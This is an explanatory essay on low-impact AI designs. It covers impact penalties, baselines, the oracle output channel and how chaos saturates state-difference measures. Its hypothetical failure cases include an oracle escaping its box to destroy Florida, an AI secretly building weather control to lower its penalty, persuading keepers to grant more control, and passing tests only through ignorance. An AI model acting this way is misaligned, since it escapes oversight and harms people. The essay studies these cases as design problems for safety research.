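# Why low-impact AI designs exempt the AI's own output, and whether the exemption is justified

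## What is a low-impact AI, and what is its output channel?

A low-impact AI is an AI designed to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The older term is "reduced impact". The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant to address the worry that a machine far more capable than the people who give it orders could carry out a harmless-sounding order in a disastrous way.

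*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from orders that can become dangerous when a powerful AI carries them out. A weak AI told to filter the spam from an email account will sort messages, but a very powerful one could also shut down the internet, since an account that receives no mail receives no spam. An AI could likewise satisfy the order "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The AI needs no malice to do these things, because the orders leave out nearly everything that the person giving them cares about.

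A list of prohibitions added to the order, such as "don't kill anyone", "don't imprison anyone" and "don't make people miserable", would have to grow with the AI's power, because each new ability brings new ways of doing harm. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls such a list a blacklist, which fails as soon as the AI can affect something that nobody thought to include. The designers of low-impact AI instead leave the order crude and add a general pressure against changing things. If this works, the AI filters a few more messages and otherwise leaves the world alone. They hope that "have few side effects" is easier to define, or to teach, than "have no bad side effects", because "bad" depends on the whole of human values.

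*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) connects the idea with a test case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is well beyond present technology, so the AI would have to be powerful. Low-impact research is about the requirement that the AI do nothing else.

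### The score and the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the design in one line:

U = u − μR

U is the overall score, which the AI tries to maximize. The term u measures success at the task, such as spam caught or paperclips made. R is the impact penalty, which grows with the difference the AI makes to the world. The weight μ (mu) sets how heavily the penalty counts against task success. The AI does best by doing nothing if μ is very large, and behaves much as it would without a penalty if μ is very small.

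Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but not on R. If u counted paperclips without limit, a plan to turn the planet into paperclip factories would have an enormous R but also an enormous u, and whether the AI adopted it would depend on which grew faster. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong 2012) gives an example in which u rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. If u is rescaled so that no paperclips count as 0 and a thousand count as 1, an AI that makes nothing and disturbs nothing scores 0. Any plan for which μR is more than 1 scores below 0, however many paperclips it yields, so the AI does better by staying idle. No amount of success can therefore outweigh a catastrophe, provided that the catastrophe has a high enough R. The limit on u should also be fairly easy to approach, since an AI still far below it would have more to gain from drastic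 measures.

A ceiling on u would not be enough without the penalty. An AI that had made its thousand paperclips could still be uncertain whether it had miscounted. It could count again, then build better counting machines, and each step would slightly raise its expected score. Without a penalty to outweigh these gains, even a tiny one would be reason enough to continue.

Armstrong and Levinstein write that R has no upper bound, but the first concrete R they propose is the largest gap between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With this R, the protection has to come from the weight μ, which must be high enough that the penalty for a catastrophe outweighs anything the AI could gain from the task. The argument still holds, but it now depends on the value of μ, and they admit that nobody knows the correct one.

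### The world without the AI

R measures the difference from a baseline, which Armstrong and Levinstein chose to be the world in which the AI was never turned on.

Such a world is unlikely ever to exist, because people who build an AI mean to use it. The proposal therefore defines that world by a specific physical event. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through a noisy stretch, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts. ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Both are ordinary physical events, so an AI that understands some physics can forecast the probable future after each. R measures how much the two forecasts differ.

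The designers can make ¬X as improbable as they like, because what the world would be like given ¬X does not depend on how probable ¬X is. In the same way, a person can work out what a lottery win would do for her finances even if she is very unlikely to win. The definition would fail only if ¬X had a probability of exactly zero, and the noisy wire keeps the probability above zero.

If the AI fails to start, its builders will probably look for the fault and try again, so the world after ¬X would soon contain the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein point to separate techniques for making the AI ignore those later attempts. If the builders can see the AI running, the two worlds immediately differ in what the builders know and whom they tell. The AI therefore sits in a sealed box that hides from everyone outside whether it is on, so that any visible difference between the worlds comes from the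 AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. The penalty, rather than the box, is supposed to restrain the AI.

Other designs build the baseline from a null action, which means doing nothing or, for an AI that writes messages, sending an empty one. For an AI that answers questions, the choice of baseline determines whether the machine's running counts as one of the AI's effects. It does if the baseline is a world in which the AI never started. If the baseline is the null action, only the difference between sending an answer and sending an empty message counts.

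Naiff and Goel go through the possible baselines and find a fault in each:

- An AI that compares the present with the moment it started has a reason to undo whatever other people have done since.
- Comparison with a world in which the AI never acted gives it a reason to reverse its own earlier actions, even when people have come to rely on them.
- Comparison with a world in which it does nothing from now on avoids both faults, but doing nothing is not always harmless. A self-driving car that does nothing as it reaches a bend will crash.

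Some form of inaction has nevertheless remained the usual choice, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). For example, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), the agent estimates the value of each available action and subtracts the value of doing nothing at that moment.

### Chaotic and foreseeable effects

Whatever the baseline, some differences from it are chaotic effects, which grow from a tiny disturbance in a direction that nobody, including the AI, can predict. Naiff and Goel's example is lifting a finger. The movement affects the weather, which delays a couple by a few seconds, so they conceive a genetically different child, who goes on to alter the course of history. The consequences may be immense, but the person lifting the finger has no idea what they will be and no more reason to expect a good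 outcome than a bad one.

A foreseeable effect is a difference that shifts the probabilities the AI assigns to future events when it acts. For example, if you tell a colleague that the last train home is not running, she becomes more likely to take a taxi. She might walk or get a ride from a friend instead, but the effect is still foreseeable because you could have said beforehand that a taxi would become more likely.

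Naiff and Goel observe that when people ask somebody to avoid side effects, they usually mean effects that can be predicted to some extent. Size does not separate predictable effects from unpredictable ones. Lifting a finger may change who is alive in a hundred years, while the news about the train changes one person's evening.

### Answers and the route they take

An oracle is an AI whose only intended action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined it as a way to use a very capable AI without letting it act freely in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a physically sealed machine that can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over a single output channel. They add that even a perfect seal leaves a problem, because the AI can affect the world through its answers, and a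 clever enough oracle might persuade its keepers to give it more control. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) concerns a less obvious influence, in which an oracle's forecasts can alter the events they forecast once somebody reads them.

The output channel is the designated route by which the AI's answer reaches people, such as a single wire or text field. Any other route by which the AI affects the world is a back channel, whether it's a robot arm or a stray radio signal from the AI's circuits. A reader of one of Armstrong's posts objected that output could be very hard to define. Armstrong replied that in his example it could be defined as the signal on one particular wire, as long as nobody learned anything useful by another route.

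A low-impact AI may be mobile, unconfined and equipped with tools, but it stays put because leaving would lower its score. This distinguishes it from an oracle, which is defined by limits on what it is able to do, though one machine can be both. Armstrong (2013), in *Reduced impact AI*, imagines a comet on course for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon to vaporise it but lack the data to aim, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI is mobile and has no serious containment. Armstrong wants a design that makes it hand over the coordinates and nothing else, then switch itself off.

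### How the proposal developed

Most of these pieces first appeared in Armstrong's posts on the discussion forum LessWrong. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (early 2012) already contains the penalty, the capped measure of success and the chance event X, although X there determines whether the source code one AI writes for a second survives transmission along a wire. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013) added a deliberately unrealistic worked example, and its title echoes "domesticity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the idea. *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* (11 November 2013) introduced the output channel. In *High impact from low impact* (April 2015), Armstrong wrote that a special channel for large effects "feels like cheating" and proposed a scheme with two AIs that does without one. In *The AI, the best human advisor* (July 2015), he described all his designs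 as a restriction that keeps impact low plus a "trick" that lets some larger impact through, and he listed the output channel among the tricks. The paper with Levinstein combines the restrictions and the tricks. Its title page is dated 2015, but it came out as a preprint only in 2017, and later authors cite it under that year. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* introduced it that May as a write-up of the various ideas. Researchers still build on this line of work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, lists the paper among earlier impact measures and extends one of the methods that came after it.

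### The puzzle

Armstrong called the output channel a trick because, without something like it, the penalty conflicts with the purpose of asking the AI. The governments in the comet story want the coordinates in order to change the future. The comet makes the planet uninhabitable if the AI stays off, and people live if it starts and answers correctly. An AI could hardly make a larger difference between the world after X and the world after ¬X, and R measures the size of that difference whether or not people wanted it. If the penalty has enough weight, the AI would do best to withhold the coordinates.

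Smaller tasks raise the same difficulty. Arbital's example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. Its owners want people to notice the new colour and enjoy whatever benefit pink cars were supposed to bring, but those reactions are further changes to the world by any simple count. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people want low *negative* impact, not low impact as such. The penalty covers change in general because people cannot say in advance which impacts will be negative. But an answer is useful only if it changes something, and a penalty on change does not by itself separate the requested change from the rest. The easiest remedy Armstrong and Levinstein offer is to leave the AI's output out of the penalty.

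## Why does a simple impact measure rate every answer as high-impact?

Suppose somebody asks an oracle whether 97 is prime, and the word YES appears on a screen. She does nothing with the information, so the example leaves aside the effects of people acting on an answer. The answer still changes the world slightly. The circuits and pixels give off heat. She says "oh" and leans back in her chair, which moves the air in the room. She also gets up a second later than she would have if the screen had stayed blank.

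From there the disturbance spreads through the atmosphere and other people's daily lives. Eventually, the weather and even which people are alive differ from what they would have been. A measure that simply compares the two worlds therefore gives an enormous difference, which is about equally large whatever the oracle writes or does.

### How fast a disturbance grows in the air

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, worked out in 1969 why a small error in a weather forecast grows. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues summarise his result. In a simplified model of turbulence with enough energy in its small eddies, errors double faster at smaller scales. An error about one gust soon spoils the forecast for the eddy around it, and that error then spoils the forecast for the storm. Because the early doublings are so quick,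 the error reaches the scale of the storm in a finite time, and each further reduction in the initial error delays this by less.

Since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere, researchers run a weather model twice from nearly identical starting points and track how the runs diverge. The gap stops growing once the runs differ as much as two randomly chosen possible states of the weather. Meteorologists call this saturation.

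In 2019 Zhang and colleagues ran the European weather centre's operational model ten times, with starting data that differed by only a tenth of the uncertainty in the model's real starting data. After 15 days, each run was nearly indistinguishable from a random pick of the weather for that date. One run showed northern Europe slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold, but northern Europe had a severe cold spell and most of the United States was close to normal. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a tenfold improvement in the starting data could extend useful forecasts, which then reached about 10 days ahead, by at most 5 days.

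In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig began with differences a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They describe how such differences grow in a conventional model, which solves the equations of fluid motion. Where storms are forming, the clouds in two runs lose all resemblance within 6 to 12 hours. Waves carry the differences outward, which keep growing until even the planet-wide wind patterns in the two runs are unrelated after about two weeks.

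A reader leaning back in her chair disturbs the air far less than any of these experiments did, and no global model is fine enough to represent her movement. The claim that it eventually changes the weather everywhere is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. On Lorenz's account, smaller disturbances grow faster, so starting with a smaller one delays the outcome only a little.

### Where machine-learned weather models disagree

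In the past few years, meteorologists have built models that are trained on archives of past weather instead of solving equations. These models forecast very well, but they do not reproduce Lorenz's picture. Selz and Craig tested six of them, and none showed the early growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some had no rapid early growth and no sign of a limit on prediction. Others had rapid growth that came from numerical noise, and in some cases it vanished when the model ran on a different kind of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones over five days, but the models did not reproduce the fast initial growth well.

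One explanation is that these models' training data leave out the small scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve identically designed networks, varying only the data. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step developed rapid error growth much like that of the true system. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals did not, although their forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate. This suggests that the models lack rapid error growth because of what their training data leave out, so its absence from the models is no reason to think that the real atmosphere lacks it.

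Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly. They took GraphCast, one of the machine-learned models, and used their knowledge of the weather that followed to adjust its starting conditions and bring its forecasts closer to that weather. Across 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. They argue that no such starting conditions should exist if small errors wipe out all large-scale predictability in two weeks.

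Some of the gain probably comes from adjustments that compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. The length of the limit is therefore still disputed.

For an impact measure, though, the dispute is mostly about when the reader's movement would affect the world's weather. Vonich and Hakim also ran GraphCast from pairs of slightly different starting points, and from the third day the gap between the forecasts doubled about once a day until it levelled off. Hassanzadeh and colleagues stress that the machine-learned models are still chaotic, even though they lack the extra-fast error growth at small scales. A weak link from small scales to large ones would delay the effect, and only a link of exactly zero would prevent it.

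### How a delay of one second spreads through people

The reader who gets up a second late may miss a lift and arrive late to a meeting. The others in the meeting then leave at slightly different times, and each changes the timing of somebody else's day. In Naiff and Goel's example, the lifted finger led to a couple conceiving a different child. Conception is especially sensitive to timing because a slight shift can change which sperm reaches the egg. The new child then meets, delays and marries people the other child would not have, and the changes multiply with each generation.

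There are reasons to expect chaos in human behaviour too, though the evidence is weaker than for the weather because nobody can rerun a city with one person a second late. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, a small uncertainty about their state typically nearly triples in less than a second. Markets probably contain some chaos too. But plenty of human behaviour is predictable, according to the same page, and many one-second delays surely alter nothing that matters. Even so, people could not absorb every change if the weather turned out differently, because a storm over one city rather than another moves thousands of meetings at once.

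Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this breakfast should count as low impact, since many other minor events could have swung such a close election. But a measure that only compares the two resulting worlds cannot rate the breakfast as low impact, because the worlds have different people in office.

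### A measure of difference, and an example with one number

The crudest measure counts how many things an action affects. Arbital points out that this fails even without chaotic effects. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, whose gravity slightly tugs on everything the twitch can ever reach, out to the far side of the galaxy. Every other action does the same, so every action gets the same count.

It seems better to measure how far things move, so that an infinitesimal tug adds only an infinitesimal amount. Take the world that follows an action and the world that would have followed the null action from the same starting state, and measure the distance between them. The distance could be the total displacement of all atoms, or any other number that grows as the worlds become less alike. The AI does not know the exact starting state, so it averages over the possibilities:

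R(action) = average distance between the world after the action and the world after the null action

A state-difference measure scores an action by how much it changes the state of the world. Over the first few seconds it works as intended, because a word on a screen moves very little and a bomb moves a great deal. Chaos then amplifies the small effects until the word scores about as high as the bomb.

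A standard example from mathematics shows how. A single number x between 0 and 1 stands in for the whole world. Each step doubles x and drops the digit before the decimal point, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Mathematicians write this rule as x → 2x mod 1.

Suppose the word YES shifts x by 10⁻¹², a millionth of a millionth. Each step doubles the gap between the worlds with and without the word, so after n steps the gap is 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹². After 20 steps it is only about a millionth. But 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹², so after about 40 steps the gap is as large as the range from 0 to 1 allows. If a step lasted a day, as with the daily doubling in GraphCast, that would take less than six weeks.

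The gap cannot keep doubling after that, because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1. Let s be the fractional part of what the gap would be if it had kept doubling. The disturbed number is then either s above the undisturbed one, with probability 1 − s, or it has wrapped round and is 1 − s below, with probability s. The average distance is s(1 − s) + s(1 − s), or 2s(1 − s). For all but a few special starting gaps, s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the steps, and the average of 2s(1 − s) over that range is 1/3. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are also 1/3 apart on average, so after 40 steps the two worlds are, on average, as far apart as two unrelated worlds.

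Now let the AI choose among four actions:

| Action | First shift in x | Steps until the gap is near its limit | Average gap from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | never | 0 |
| Write YES | 10⁻¹² | about 40 | 1/3 |
| Write NO | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 38 | 1/3 |
| Wreck a city | about 0.1 | about 3 | 1/3 |

Wrecking the city causes an initial shift a hundred billion times larger than the word YES does, but the gap saturates only 37 steps sooner. If the AI adds up the gaps over the next 10,000 steps, wrecking the city scores less than half a percent higher than the word.

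Some facts about the real world are stable rather than chaotic, such as whether a city is standing. A measure that includes such facts will rate wrecking the city somewhat higher, by an amount that depends on what else it counts. If it adds up the displacement of every atom, the rubble of one city adds very little to a total that already includes all the air on Earth.

### Permanent silence or no restraint

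These scores can go into the formula U = u − μR. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for silence, and let R be 0 for silence and 1/3 for everything else. Silence then scores 0, and a correct answer scores 1 − μ/3.

If μ is more than 3, the answer scores below zero and the AI stays silent. Every answer has the same R, so the AI stays silent on every question. This makes it safe, but no more useful than an AI that is never turned on.

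If μ is less than 3, the AI answers, but the penalty no longer affects how it answers. Suppose a quick calculation gives it a 99 percent chance of being right, while seizing every computer in the country to check the result gives it 99.9 percent. The penalty subtracts μ/3 from both plans, so the AI seizes the computers for the extra 0.9 percentage points. Changing μ cannot help, because any μ large enough to stop the seizure also stops the quick calculation. μ was supposed to set how much disruption the AI would accept for a given gain, but after saturation it only determines whether the AI acts at all.

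Silence scores zero here because the baseline is the null action. If the baseline is instead a world in which the AI was never turned on, silence also has an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein note that particles end up in different places just because the AI started, and that the difference compounds. Silence then scores −μ/3 and a correct answer still scores 1 − μ/3, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice at any value of μ. Arbital describes the result as an AI that behaves as though it had no impact penalty.

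The choice of baseline therefore determines how the design fails. If the AI never answers, its builders would notice on the first day, and nobody would be hurt. But an AI whose penalty no longer affects its choices might answer questions normally for a long time before it found a reason to do something drastic.

### Steering the weather at no extra cost

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky describes a further problem, which he calls chaotic permissiveness. An AI that has written one word has already rearranged the future atmosphere as thoroughly as anything could. If it then directs a hurricane at a particular coast, the air molecules end up in different places again, but on average no further from where they would have been, so the hurricane adds nothing to the penalty. Unlike a penalty on foreseeable effects alone, a state-difference measure does not distinguish a directed hurricane from an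 accidental one.

In the one-number world, steering takes very little force. The AI can put x at any chosen value after 40 steps by shifting it at most 2⁻⁴⁰ at the start, slightly less than the accidental shift from the word YES. Deliberate steering can even lower the penalty. If the AI always steers x to 0.5, x ends up an average of 1/4 away from the undisturbed number, compared with 1/3 after an accidental shift.

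The AI does need precise information. To land within a hundredth of its target, it would have to know the starting value of x to about 14 decimal places, and nobody will ever know the atmosphere that well. AI Impacts argues for this reason that even an unlimited intelligence could not set off a long chain of chaotic events and predict where it would end. But it also calls the weather partly controllable, if the controller corrects its inputs every day as the uncertainty grows. So an AI could not aim a hurricane a year ahead with one word, but it might have some influence on the weather over a few days by making repeated adjustments.

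Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, illustrate how much more chosen changes to the weather can do than random ones. Hurricane Fiona ran north to Canada in 2022, and they had a computer search for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would send it elsewhere. With those changes, the simulated storm turned sharply west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, and became more intense than Sandy. They then made 1,000 random changes of similar average size, and none produced a storm remotely like that one.

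The simulation is far from a working weapon. Its grid squares were roughly 300 kilometres across, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and no machine could make such changes across a whole region of the atmosphere by displaying text. But the simulation does distinguish steering the weather from disturbing it. A state-difference measure fails to do this because, a few weeks later, the aimed run and the 1,000 random ones would presumably all differ from an undisturbed run by about the same amount.

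An impact penalty meant to discourage large projects can give an AI a reason to start one. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI with a series of tasks secretly builds a weather-control system during the first task, so that its later actions will no longer disturb the air and will incur a smaller penalty.

### Saturation as the AI's world model grows

The AI has to calculate R from its own model of the world, which may at first contain few causal connections. At that stage, it might represent the word YES as changing one reader's beliefs and nothing else on the planet. It would then give the word a low R and a wrecked city a high one, and it would behave well in every test. As it learns more physics, it may work out that each of its actions affects everything the consequences can ever reach, and all the scores would then rise to the maximum.

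Yudkowsky warns in the Arbital entry that this could happen after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Its good behaviour in testing would have been real, but would have depended on its ignorance.

Work on weather models by Hassanzadeh and colleagues offers a partial parallel, although it was not about impact penalties. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, tiny disturbances grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour version they grew quickly, with the smallest growing fastest. An AI estimating its effect on next week's weather would rate a small disturbance as minor if it used the 24-hour version, but far higher if it used the 1-hour version.

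The 24-hour version also forecast much better, giving useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with 2.0 for the 1-hour version. An AI can become very good at predicting the world while its model still understates how far small disturbances spread, so designers could not tell from its forecasting record how close its penalty is to saturation. A finer model, or just a textbook on chaos, might correct the understatement. For some of the models that Selz and Craig tested, switching to a different processor was enough to change how fast a tiny disturbance grew.

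## Does counting only foreseeable effects solve the problem?

A state-difference measure compares two particular worlds, and chaos makes any two worlds diverge. The usual fix is to compare the AI's forecasts of those worlds instead, so that only foreseeable effects count. If the AI can't predict how a disturbance will change the weather, its forecast for next month is the same with or without the disturbance, so the disturbance adds nothing to the penalty.

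### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

The AI can't simply compare each exact world's probability given X with its probability given ¬X. An exact world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so one of the two probabilities is always zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore begin with coarse-graining, or treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of large-scale variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or even billions of these variables, so that an AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them. The list can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but not the AI's own use, which differs as soon as the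 AI starts.

Write V_w for the values that the variables take in world w. All worlds with the same values form one cell, and the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

The AI estimates the probability of each cell if the AI starts and if it stays off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all cells. The billions of variables serve only to sort possible worlds into cells, so nobody has to measure them.

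*The mathematics of reduced impact* warns that the AI must make the two estimates separately and then subtract. If it estimated the difference between the worlds directly, chaotic effects would count again. The AI could be sure that its starting up moves a hurricane somewhere, without any idea where, and it would then estimate a large difference.

Counting only foreseeable effects makes a large difference in the one-number world, where x doubles at every step and writing YES shifts it by 10⁻¹². Suppose the AI knows the starting value of x to within a millionth, so that its forecast is a band of values a millionth wide. Writing YES moves the band by a millionth of its width, which changes the probability of anything the AI might predict about x by at most one in a million. Later steps can't increase that change, because they stretch and fold the original and shifted bands by the same rule.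 The values of x with and without YES still end up 1/3 apart on average, but the probabilities in the two forecasts never differ by more than a millionth. Wrecking a city shifts x by 0.1, which moves the band clear of its old position, so the gap in probability between the forecasts is immediately 1.

Even that gap fades after about 20 steps, when the AI's forecast of x is equally vague whether the city is wrecked or intact. A penalty that covered only the distant future would miss the destruction, so the list of variables has to cover the near future too. It should also include lasting facts, such as whether a city is standing.

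Deliberate steering now counts, because an AI that aims a hurricane at a coast expects it to arrive there.

Counting only foreseeable effects also gives the result Armstrong and Levinstein want in the election breakfast example. Suppose the AI thinks that apricots make the capricious voter 10 percentage points more likely to choose Alice, and that his vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the election. Serving apricots then raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.0001. The penalty stays that small even if he does swing the result, because it depends on what the AI could predict at breakfast. Rigging the count to raise her chance from 50 to 99 percent would give a gap of 0.49.

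In 2013 Armstrong described a box surrounded by a chaotic gas, and Christiano had suggested a similar barrier the year before. Under a state-difference measure, the gas would increase the measured impact because it amplifies every disturbance that leaves the box. When the AI compares forecasts, the gas helps because it turns small pushes at its inner edge into motions at its outer edge that the AI could not have predicted with or without the pushes. A robot that smashed through the wall and the gas would still have foreseeable effects, so the barrier keeps the accidental effects of computing from being penalized but does not do the same for large deliberate actions.

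### A sneeze and a hurricane

The comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact* contain a long argument from 2012 about whether this works. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would fill the world with nanotechnology to cancel the butterfly effects of its existence and return events to the course they would have taken without it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but disagreed with this objection. He pointed out that the AI can gain at most 1 from the task, so a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology would rule it out. He added that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that moving electrons inside a computer hardly changes what the AI should believe about the world outside.

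Yudkowsky answered with a story. A woman asks an oracle whether a certain computer program ever stops running. The oracle answers yes, and reading the answer makes her sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in whatever way most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano replied that the sneeze may be causally connected to the hurricane without changing its probability. In his model, the hurricane is the XOR ("exclusive or") of a million small events, including the sneeze, so it forms if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event changes the outcome, so the sneeze decides whether Florida is hit. But if even one of the other events is as random as a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50 percent with or without the sneeze.

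The AI might know a good deal about the other events. Suppose there is only one, and the AI is 99 percent sure whether it happens. Adding the sneeze then moves the hurricane's probability from 1 percent to 99 percent or the other way, a change of 0.98. Each further independent event of the same kind multiplies the change by another 0.98:

| Other events | How sure the AI is of each | How far the sneeze shifts the hurricane's probability |
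|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82 percentage points |
| 100 | 99% | 13 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 82 percentage points |

With 1,000 other events, the shift is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. With Christiano's million events, it would have more than 8,700 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

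No real hurricane is an exact XOR, but Christiano said that his argument needs only an outcome that is sensitive enough to many inputs. He said it doesn't need true randomness either, because even in a deterministic world, an AI with limited computing power couldn't work out most of the inputs. He cited a theorem from complexity theory, Yao's XOR lemma: roughly, if single bits are somewhat hard to compute, the XOR of many of them is almost impossible to guess better than by chance. The XOR model leaves out inputs that push steadily in one direction, such as a warmer sea. An AI that heated the Gulf of Mexico would foreseeably make hurricanes more likely, and the penalty should count that.

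A commenter called wedrifid objected that, in the story as told, the laws of physics produce a hurricane without the sneeze and none with it, and that the "background probability" Christiano spoke of only reflects somebody's ignorance. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, describes how both can be right. The tornado would not occur in an otherwise identical world without the flap of the butterfly's wings, yet it is equally probable with or without the flap. The paper argues that such cases are common in chaotic systems over long periods. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether the penalty should depend on what would have happened without the action or on how the action changes the probabilities. Christiano's proposal uses the probabilities, as the AI estimates them when it decides what to do. On that definition, the Florida story fails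 at the point where the oracle "realises" what the sneeze did, because an oracle that can't work this out has no missing hurricane to imitate.

The AI must calculate R when it decides. If it recalculated R after the hurricane season, it would know what the weather had been in its own world but would have only a vague forecast for the world without the AI. The two would differ enormously whatever the AI had done. Christiano admitted that a penalty defined by the AI's beliefs has "huge problems", since designers would need access to those beliefs and the resulting system might not be stable.

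Wedrifid also pointed out that the sneeze does change the probability by more than zero, as long as the AI has some information, however slight, about each of the other events. Christiano thought the difference between zero and 2 to the power of minus a billion was pedantic, unless a design treats exactly zero as a special case.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, as one alternative, that an AI has low impact if nobody could later detect that it had run, much as a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably changed little. The test uses an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and all the data from a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on. Perfect low impact requires this reasoner's probabilities to be identical with and without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that such a reasoner might always detect the AI, however little it did, because even chaotic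 traces are evidence. They therefore measure the share of the data that the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. The more the AI changed the world, the smaller this share would be. (They call the share R, but it rises as detection gets harder, when a penalty should fall, so the formula needs to be inverted.) Counting only foreseeable effects works more simply when the forecasts come from a reasoner who cannot trace effects through chaos.

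### An answer whose consequences are predictable

Wedrifid then offered an example without a sneeze. Somebody again asks the oracle whether a Turing machine halts, but this time the machine is built so that the answer proves a theorem. The researchers don't yet realise it, but the theorem is the key to new applied physics that will lead to a new way of producing energy. The oracle works this out, and from what it knows of psychology and economics, it can predict the few ways in which society is likely to develop after that. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because it would tell the researchers how significant the answer is. The oracle concludes that it must minimise how much it changes the world, and the story ends with an explosion.

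Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid. In his own version, the answer would predictably lead a researcher to leave her partner, and the oracle would then go to extreme lengths to reunite them. For him, one predictable butterfly effect is enough to show that we can't count on every answer being like the sneeze.

These examples don't refute Christiano's calculation, because they involve a different kind of effect. Each step in wedrifid's chain is likely given the one before it, and the AI can predict this when it answers, so comparing forecasts counts the effects in full. Christiano replied by proposing to count only effects in the first hour and let people read the answer afterwards. He did not claim that comparing forecasts would make the answer's later effects small.

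It is less clear that the oracle would respond with an explosion. Blowing something up is also a foreseeable change, and it would lower R only if it brought the forecast closer to the baseline than the alternatives did. Using the null action as the baseline removes the trap in the story, because silence then scores zero by definition, even if the researchers learn something from it. But the oracle would then stay silent, and the researchers would get no answer.

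### Victims whom nobody can name

Yudkowsky raises a different worry on Arbital, asking whether an AI that ignores unforeseeable effects could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. He suspects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the map with the territory by treating the AI's ignorance of a harm as though the harm did not exist.

Whether the poison counts depends on which variables are on the list. Suppose about 8,000 people die in an ordinary year in a city of a million, and the AI can forecast the total to within a hundred or so. A poison that kills 1,000 residents at random raises each person's risk of dying by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the AI would find only a tiny gap if it looked at residents one at a time. But if the list includes the number of deaths in the city, the gap is close to 1, because a total above 8,500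 is almost impossible without the poison and almost certain with it.

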